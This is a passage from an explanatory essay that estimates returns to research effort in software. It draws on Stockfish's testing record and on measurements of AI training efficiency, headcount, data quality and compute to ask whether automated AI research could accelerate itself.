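| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

With λ at 0.39, doubling the number of tests makes progress only 31% faster at first. With β at 0.48, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28% if the number of tests stays the same. To restore the old pace, developers would have to run 2.3 times as many tests. In the long run, doubling the number of tests makes the engine 1.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise be.

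The estimate of r is below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but only by a little more than one standard error. A 95% range would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so r could be on either side of the threshold.

Erdil and colleagues could separate β from λ because the number of tests rose and fell while efficiency mostly climbed. They could also reject the hypothesis that testing has no effect on progress (p = 0.004), which they could not do for research in the US economy. To check the model, they fitted it to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest. It assigned the later data about 16 times the probability that a model without research effort did. That advantage is modest, and Erdil and colleagues say a different specification could overturn the finding.

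### The neural network of 2020

The largest single improvement in the record came in August 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions. A chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Stockfish had previously scored them with rules that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. The network was trained on the scores of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, it runs efficiently on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

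The network added about 90 Elo points in the project's tests. By the conversion above, that nearly doubled efficiency in one step, more than an average year's progress. Doggers reported a larger gain of 130 points for the first full release with the network, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

A jump like this can distort an estimate. If a model assumes that random variation follows a bell curve, a gain many times the usual size is practically impossible, so the fit has to change β or λ to explain it. Erdil and colleagues instead used a family of distributions that allows for rare, very large gains. Even so, when they simulated histories from the fitted model, jumps as big as the one in 2020 were uncommon.

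They also made sure that the jump fell within the first 80% of the data in their prediction test. Otherwise neither model would have learned that jumps happen, and whichever one happened to assign more probability to unexpected changes would have won.

The idea for the network came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the Stockfish community adapted it, but the model treats the network as a lucky result of Stockfish's own testing. The number of tests leaves out the work done on shogi and the computing used to produce the training data. The Stockfish team trained networks for version 18, released in January 2026, on more than 100 billion positions scored by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. If such outside contributions grew faster than the number of tests, total research effort did too, and r is lower than 0.83.

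### Why the quick estimate fails

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and well above the threshold of 1.

The quick estimate assumes that efficiency was already growing at its long-run rate. But with the fitted r of 0.83, effort growth of 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency was growing much faster than that, so its growth should have been slowing, and the 55% is an average over the slowdown.

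If the number of tests grew smoothly at 23% a year, β and λ had their fitted values, and chance played no part, efficiency growth that averaged 55% a year over a decade would fall from about 165% a year at the start to about 30% at the end. The final rate would still be well above the long-run rate. Growth falls toward the long-run rate slowly because λ is small, so increasing the number of tests does little to speed up progress, while each gain makes the next one harder.

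The real history was less smooth, because the neural network arrived late in the record. But the same problem could affect any young field with rapid early gains. Someone who had only the two average growth rates would have concluded that r was far above 1, with no way to notice the mistake.

### Whether effort follows promise

Erdil and colleagues' main doubt about their estimate is that research effort may respond to progress. Developers may run more tests when they see a promising new direction. Testing and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests contributed little, and the fit would overstate the effect of testing. The true λ would be lower than the estimate, and probably r as well.

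Something like this seems to have happened after 2020. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the number of changes and ideas increased significantly once Stockfish included the neural network. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if developers run more tests when improvements become hard to find.

Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. A large donation of computers to Stockfish might qualify if it had nothing to do with how promising the research looked at the time. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable and found none with enough data. The finding that testing affects progress therefore depends on the assumption that people did not simply test more when the research looked more promising.

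The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort. Fishtest needs about four times as many games to detect an improvement half as large. If improvements have become smaller, each test probably uses more computing than it used to, and effort has probably grown faster than 23% a year. Computing is a large part of that effort. The Stockfish team describes reliable access to testing resources as key to the engine's progress, and by version 16 Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

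### Adapting to faster machines

Some of the progress in chess engines may have depended on computers getting faster. Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguishes improvements that help on any machine from those that adapt the software to new, faster machines. If hardware stopped improving, developers could keep making the first kind of improvement, but the second would run out.

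Christiano proposed measuring the difference with two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the new engine gets just enough computing power to equal it. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the old engine gets just enough computing power to equal it. If the old engine uses 100 times as much computing power as the new one in the first match but 10,000 times as much in the second, much of the progress was adaptation.

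A programmer who posts as hippke (2021) ran similar tests in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In the other direction, Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the computing. The two factors are nearly equal, which suggests little adaptation over those eight years, though the second figure comes from only ten games.

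On a modern computer, Stockfish 13 could match Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, while examining 1/800 as many positions per move. When both engines ran at full speed, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. By hippke's estimate, 200 times as much computing had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, but it was still 941 points below Stockfish's. If each further doubling of computing added as many points, Rebel would need another 26 doublings to catch up, or tens of millions of times as much computing. The gain from 25 years of software research was therefore a factor of 800 at Rebel's level of play and much larger at Stockfish's.

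This also complicates the conversion from Elo to efficiency, because the number of points gained from extra computing depends on how much the engine already has. In hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), each halving of computing lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points at high speeds, but by up to 335 at very low speeds. The figure of 143 in the conversion corresponds to a rule in Stockfish's *Useful data* that a 1% speed-up adds 1.43 points in the slower games. The project recommends that rule only for speed-ups of less than about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues apply it to a decade of progress.

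Direct comparisons show that the conversion can be wrong in either direction:

| Versions compared | Elo gain in the project's own tests | Efficiency gain by the conversion | Efficiency gain measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 13 | 631 | 82 times | 32 times |
| 14 to 17, slower games | 164 | 3.1 times | 16 times |

r would be about 0.65 if the first mismatch applied to the whole record, and about 2 if the second did. These are simple extrapolations, but they show that the choice of conversion can change r by more than the standard error of 0.15.

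The conversion even affects whether progress seems to be slowing. In the slower games that the Computer Chess Index (2026) reports, Stockfish gained 245 rating points in the three years to version 13, but only a quarter as many, 61, in the three years between versions 14 and 17. Yet between versions 14 and 17, the computing time needed for equally strong play fell by a factor of 16, so efficiency doubled roughly every ten months. Ratings probably understate recent gains because strong engines draw so many of their games. In the fast games, computing time fell by a factor of only 6, so the newer software gains more when it has more computing time to use.

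### Four fields with one growth rate each

Most software has no record like Stockfish's. Erdil and colleagues still estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), SAT solvers and linear programming. For each field, they had only one average growth rate of efficiency, and they measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on the subject each year.

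A single growth rate is not enough to determine β, λ and the amount of random variation. The analysis therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. The prior for r was deliberately vague, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Quick estimate of r | Median r | 90% range |
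|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1. Epoch AI doesn't describe any of them as significantly above 1, although the 90% range for SAT solvers excludes 1.

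The SAT result is also the least reliable, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time rather than measuring it. They based it on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and on the finding by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But Fichte and colleagues counted solved problems, and that count does not convert into a growth rate.

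The measures of effort are weak too. Many people who publish on linear programming apply it to practical problems rather than improve the solvers, and commercial developers may improve a solver without publishing. For image recognition and reinforcement learning, efficiency means how much computation or experience a program needs to learn. Neither necessarily tracks research output, so comparing these values of r with the threshold of 1 is only suggestive.

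A single growth rate can still make extreme values such as 0.03 or 30 unlikely, if the law of motion holds and the number of authors is a fair measure of effort. The ranges in the table are far narrower than the prior. But the data aren't enough to test either assumption or to show whether the extra researchers caused the progress. They also provide little information about β and λ separately. For example, the 90% range for λ in image recognition runs from 0.29 to 6.

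The medians also stay fairly close to the quick estimates, and the quick method failed for Stockfish. If it overestimated r by the same factor in these four fields, r would be about 1.4 for SAT solvers and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other three. There is no evidence that the error is equally large in these fields, but it can't be checked from one average growth rate.

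## Training efficiency of image and language models

The records for AI models are much less complete than Stockfish's. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train their leading models, and outsiders have no log of the experiments behind each improvement. Researchers have still estimated how fast training efficiency has improved. Their estimates for language models range from about 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, so r could be well below 1 or well above it.

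Here, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, so faster or cheaper chips do not affect it. If developers need a third as many operations as last year to train an equally good model, A has tripled.

### Two ways to measure efficiency

The most direct way to measure training efficiency is to compare the training compute of models that reached the same score at different dates. OpenAI did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

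The method requires several models with nearly the same score and known training compute, and few such models exist. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, shows how badly a small sample can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after a rival model, Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 was trained with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency grows more than 200-million-fold a year.

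The alternative uses models at every level of performance. Researchers fit a scaling law, an equation that relates performance to training compute, and attribute any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. As with total factor productivity, the resulting estimate of progress includes the effects of anything left out of the equation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide an example that is simple enough to follow by hand. They combined results from 38 tests into one capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and assumed that

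C = k · log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three families of Llama models, because the members of each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from the scores of the leading models and found that b had risen by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. On this estimate, A grew 6-fold a year.

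Most of the uncertainty comes from k. A grew 4-fold a year with the value from the Llama 2 family and 20-fold with the value from Llama 3.1. The full range is from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the residual method to more than a hundred image recognition models and found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. In the full paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, they conclude that better algorithms contributed about as much to progress as extra compute did.

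The 9-month estimate has a statistical range of 4 to 25 months, which includes OpenAI's 16. But the difference may also be real, because OpenAI's method counts only improvements that help to reach an old score, while a residual also includes techniques that work only in larger models. As with chess engines, gains from such techniques would run out if hardware stopped growing, so OpenAI's slower rate may be the better guide to that case.

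### From threefold to tenfold a year

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Its average prediction error is called the loss. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others applied the residual method to more than 200 models tested on standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which people usually round to a 3-fold efficiency gain a year.

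That estimate assumes that every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false, and Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth could be much faster or as much as nine times slower.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whitfill and two coauthors found in 2025 that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year across the full training process. Epoch AI lists the same study at 3-fold and describes it as mostly about pretraining. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. It is higher mainly because it tries to include post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. There is too little public data on post-training compute to measure a trend,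 so the 10-fold figure is a judgment.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. This averages 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to the older estimates than to Ho's.

| Estimate | Performance measured | Method | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
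| OpenAI | Image recognition | Fixed score | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | Residual | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-2 comparison, 2019–2026 | Predicting text | Fixed score | 2.5-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text | Residual | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 combined tests | Residual | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Judgment | 10-fold |

### Dividing by headcount

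The usual measure of research effort is the number of people working at the leading laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a similar pace between 2022 and 2024.

When growth is this fast, the quick estimate of r has to use logarithms, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times headcount doubles. Efficiency grows 10-fold, which is 3.3 doublings, and headcount grows 2.5-fold, which is 1.3 doublings, so r is 2.5.

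| Efficiency gain per year | r if staff grow 2-fold | r if staff grow 2.5-fold | r if staff grow 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The 1.5-fold rate in the first row is for small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

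The choice of efficiency rate changes r by a factor of almost 6, compared with 1.6 for the choice of headcount growth. If headcount grows 2.5-fold, Ho's 80% range for the efficiency rate alone would put r between 0.8 and 4.3.

Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold for both rates and get an r of exactly 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's estimate is closer to the measure the threshold requires, because it gives the most weight to the computing needed to run a model, which determines how much research a given computer can do. The main source is a study of the prices of models that anyone can download. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli pools this with three slower training-based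 estimates to get 2.5-fold, and compares it with staff growth of about 2.4-fold.

These calculations combine data from different periods. The 3-fold efficiency rate comes from the whole field between 2012 and 2023, while the staff figures come mainly from a few companies since late 2022, when the success of ChatGPT set off a hiring boom. Tadepalli's price data begin in April 2024. If efficiency grew faster once the boom began, a ratio that uses the old efficiency rate and the new hiring rate is too low.

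Using averages may be less misleading here than it was for Stockfish, because effort grew 2.5-fold a year rather than 23%. With effort growing that fast, efficiency growth that started above its steady rate would close half the gap within about nine months if λ is 1, and within about two years if λ is as low as Stockfish's. An early burst of easy progress would therefore distort the average for less time.

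### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the pace of software progress in several areas of AI and computer science with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4.

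A ratio estimated from past data does not directly show what would happen if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so Tom Davidson has set out a series of corrections. They start from 1.4, the value that Erdil and colleagues found for image recognition, and end at 1.2, the central estimate in Davidson's later work with Thomas Houlden.

| Step | Change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
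| Efficiency of training image-recognition models | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish faster as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The step for capability is the largest. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can spend the saving on a better model instead of a cheaper one. Davidson asked how many doublings of the old model's speed would make it as useful as the better one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson gave more weight to the experiments and chose 2.

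The next increase covers methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts and letting a model reason before it answers. Davidson thought these would multiply r by between 1 and 2.

Davidson then lowered r because growing experimental compute, the computation that researchers use to test ideas, had contributed to past progress. The reduction is modest because Davidson argues that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which grew along with the hardware, so the number of these experiments that laboratories could run never grew much.

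The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the two doubling times for image recognition. Davidson uses OpenAI's slower rate because it excludes techniques that became useful only on larger computers.

For the last step, Davidson guessed that software could improve tenfold about ten more times before reaching physical limits, and assumed that r would fall evenly to zero along the way. Subtracting 0.5 from r allows for about three of those tenfold improvements.

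The result depends heavily on the factor of 2 for capability. With 1.7, the value from the experiments that Davidson trusts more, r is 1.0. With 2.5 it is 1.5, and without the capability correction it is 0.6. Davidson's range is 0.4 to 3.6, which seems about right for a chain of rough guesses. The corrections also suit only this starting point. Applying them to Ho's 10-fold rate, which already includes post-training, would count the post-training gains twice.

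Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their estimates fell on both sides of 1. Their central estimate for language models is 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2. They warn that the available measures of both research effort and progress are very imperfect.

### How much of the progress is better data

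Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Researchers who measure algorithmic progress as a residual cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. If a company trains the same network on better text and the network scores higher, these researchers attribute the whole gain to better algorithms.

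Millidge compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later Chinese model that performs far better even though its design and training methods are practically identical. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers used vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmark tests. AI companies also pay doctors and scientists to write problems with worked answers, and build copies of websites for models to practice on. Two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

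Millidge bases this argument on experience in the field and offers no detailed measurements. Epoch AI still finds it plausible, because the designs of GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 do not differ enough to explain the efficiency gain expected between them. The models are nearly six years apart, so at 10-fold a year the later one should be about a million times as efficient.

Some of the extra efficiency comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a laboratory cannot use such gains to build a better leading model with the same total compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found fast progress, so distillation cannot be the whole explanation.

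As a test, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, reports an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

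| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Data contributed about three times as much as model design. The combined gain is much smaller than 44-fold, the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han found little interaction between data and design in the test scores, but the efficiency gains do not multiply, so any exact division of the combined gain between data and design is doubtful.

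The experiment probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly when developers remove bad text. A large model can absorb more mediocre text without harm, and heavy filtering might leave too little to train on. Patel and Han add that much research on model design aimed to make very large training runs possible by keeping them stable or saving memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites, for example, methods that let models handle long texts without running out of memory. A test on small models with short texts would show little or no benefit from such work.

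However, the experiment covers only better selection of web text. It leaves out synthetic data and material written by experts, and the companies now spend heavily on both.

Better data also doesn't seem to explain all of the older estimates. The 3-fold rate for language models and the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 are both based on how well models predict text. Training on data that resembles exam questions should improve text prediction much less than it improves exam scores. Better data may therefore explain part of the gap between the rates of about 3-fold, which are mostly based on text prediction, and the rates of 6- to 10-fold, which are based on broader tests.

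r depends less on whether a gain came from data or algorithms than on whether more research would produce more of it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text is probably a one-time gain, since the stock of text is finite, but that AI systems could help create new practice problems and environments. Similarly, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could test many ways of filtering data by training models on the filtered data.

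Two issues with data suggest that r is lower than estimated. If developers choose data to match the tests, scores rise faster than the ability to do research, so A grows more slowly than it appears to. The doctors and scientists who write training problems also mostly work for outside suppliers, so a laboratory's headcount leaves them out. Millidge guesses that spending on data has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year, faster than headcount.

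### Whether headcount measures effort

A laboratory's staff includes salespeople, lawyers and engineers who keep its products running. If a laboratory hires these people faster than it hires researchers, its research effort grows more slowly than its headcount, and r is higher than the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues say separate figures for researchers and engineers would help, but the companies do not publish them.

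The laboratories also use ideas from universities and from each other. Their staff may have grown faster than the total number of AI researchers, much as measured research effort on chips grew faster when only Intel and AMD were counted. A wider count could therefore raise r. Headcount also doesn't account for differences in talent, which Bloom and colleagues allowed for by adjusting for wages.

The largest omission is computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. By another estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

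They therefore define effort as a mix of people and computing, and average the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose people account for a third of spending and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, while experimental compute accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, in line with the world's stock of AI chips. Effort then grows 3-fold a year. Efficiency also grows 3-fold, so r falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

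The change is small because people and computing grew at similar rates. It would be much larger if only one of them could grow. With the same shares, doubling the number of researchers while experimental compute stays fixed raises effort by only 26%, at least for small changes in the mix. An r of 1 for the combined effort would then be equivalent to an r of about one third for research labor alone.

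### Whether research productivity has fallen

No laboratory has published year-by-year figures for both its algorithmic efficiency and its research effort, so no series for language models shows research productivity falling as the series for chips and crops do. The averages still imply a steep fall. If efficiency grows at a steady 3-fold a year while staff grow 2.5-fold, research productivity falls by 60% a year, compared with 6.8% a year for chips. After three years, the same proportional improvement takes about 16 times as many people.

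For research productivity to stay constant, the growth rate of efficiency would have to rise in proportion to the research staff. If efficiency grew 3-fold in one year, it would have to grow 16-fold in the next and more than 900-fold in the year after, far more than any estimate of its growth.

Progress may have sped up somewhat. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Companies began to train models to reason at length around that time. However, the method often detects an acceleration where none exists, and the figure includes the effect of extra compute. Even if efficiency growth had risen from 3-fold to 10-fold a year over three years of such hiring, research productivity would have fallen to about an eighth of its earlier level.

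By the economists' definition, ideas for training AI models are almost certainly getting harder to find. As with chips, r can still be above 1 because efficiency has grown so fast. With efficiency growing 3-fold and staff 2.5-fold, setting λ to 1 gives a β of about 0.8, far below the US economy's value of about 3.

It is harder to say whether efficiency kept growing only because research effort multiplied. The law of motion implies that it did. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the growth rate of efficiency at a laboratory that kept its staff and computing fixed would fall by more than half by the time efficiency had tripled. But no leading laboratory has tried this. Staff, experimental compute and the size of training runs grew together, so the averages cannot separate the progress that came from researchers from the progress that larger computers alone would have produced.

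## How much AI progress depended on growing compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, faster than either staff or the stock of AI chips. Growing hardware could have raised estimates of r in two ways. Larger training runs may have made some methods more valuable, and larger research budgets let laboratories run more and bigger experiments. A laboratory whose hardware stopped growing would lose both benefits.

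### Gains that appear only at scale

The usual estimate for language models implies that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which improvements produced this gain, Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They undid the improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

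Most improvements were small. The two largest were a newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training) and a better position for the step that rescales numbers inside the network. Each made training 1.87 times as efficient. Efficiency rose 1.44-fold with a newer way of encoding word order and less than 1.2-fold with each of the rest.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes predicted a 3.4-fold gain, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

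Together, the changes tested at small scale, including the switch to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, made training about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward. Both designs follow a scaling law of the form

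loss = floor + constant · (training compute)^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes 14% of the LSTM's loss above the floor and 19% of the Transformer's, and this difference compounds with further increases. An LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to get the same 19% reduction that a Transformer gets from 10 times as much.

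One other change also mattered more at scale. A rule from 2020 told developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. Researchers found in 2022 that they should increase the amount of training text about as fast as the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas. Their estimates for a training run of 2023 size are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
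|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,400-fold |

This is a 2.1-fold improvement a year at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the paper's findings as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. For someone training a model with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount today, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, which is slower than Moore's law.

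The frontier figures are extrapolations. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and a 2023 training run used more than 10,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain would range from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold, even with the curves anchored to the measured results. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM at larger sizes. The exact multiples are unreliable, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all their variations.

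The share could be even higher. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by an AI research organization in August 2026, points to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues counted this design as a constant 2-fold gain, but two studies that Forethought cites found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute. Nobody has comparable measurements for the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Forethought suspects that it also depends on scale, because a weak model produces too few correct solutions for training to reinforce.

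### Measured progress without new ideas

If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the same models' efficiency doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers if the mixture-of-experts design always doubles efficiency.

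This is a serious problem for the law of motion, which treats A as a single number that only research can raise. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how large the error could be. In its simplest form, the residual method assumes that capability equals A · T, where T is training compute. The appendix considers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, they are useless until the laboratory gets more compute.

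| T | A | Capability if it equals A · T | Capability if it equals min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 400 |

In the second row, researchers have made the algorithms a hundred times better, but capability has not risen. In the third row, the laboratory has doubled its compute, and capability has quadrupled with no new research. An economist who divided capability by compute would find that the ratio rose from 10 to 20 and conclude that algorithmic efficiency had doubled. If research staff had also doubled, the economist would estimate an r of 1, even though the new staff had contributed nothing.

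Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because those were the methods they looked for. While compute was growing several-fold a year, a laboratory had little reason to study methods that worked best with a fixed amount of compute, and it could not have tested methods that needed far more compute than it had. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for ways to get more out of what they had, as many university groups already do. Economists call this kind of shift in research directed technical change. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many methods for using fixed compute better exist.

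There is another reason not to apply the small-scale rate to a leading laboratory. A laboratory whose hardware stopped growing now would still have an enormous amount of compute. If someone had owned a computer of 2023 size in 2012, the Transformer would have brought them its full 352-fold gain as soon as it was invented in 2017. The laboratory's further progress would depend on how many methods that work well at today's scale researchers have yet to find. Forethought makes the related point that scale-dependence could lower or raise expectations for progress on fixed hardware. It means that past progress owed more to hardware than it seemed to, but also that the methods available at one scale are a poor guide to those available at another.

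The effect on r can still be large. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.0 at the frontier rate of 2.5-fold but only 0.44 at the small-scale rate. Davidson corrected for the same problem in image recognition by multiplying r by 9/16, a slightly smaller reduction. An r of 0.44 is best read as a pessimistic estimate for a laboratory with fixed hardware, because it assumes that researchers would gain nothing from changing what they look for.

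### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Even if the gains were real and did not depend on scale, researchers would still have needed compute to discover them, because they often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. How much this limits an automated laboratory depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

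A laboratory's purchases can reveal this elasticity. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips per researcher, and the price of chips halves while pay stays the same. It would move to 400 chips per researcher if the elasticity is 2, to 200 if it is 1, and to 141 if it is 0.5. It would stay at 100 if the elasticity is zero. So when compute gets cheaper, its share of the budget rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

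The same number determines what happens when a laboratory adds researchers without adding compute. Economists usually use this formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs:

speed of progress = (½ · compute^ρ + ½ · labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

If compute stays at its present level, the formula gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
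|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a limit. Progress would then slow down again as ideas get harder to find, because extra labor could no longer compensate. The elasticity makes little difference when labor grows 10-fold but an enormous difference when it grows 1,000-fold.

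### Two answers from the same data

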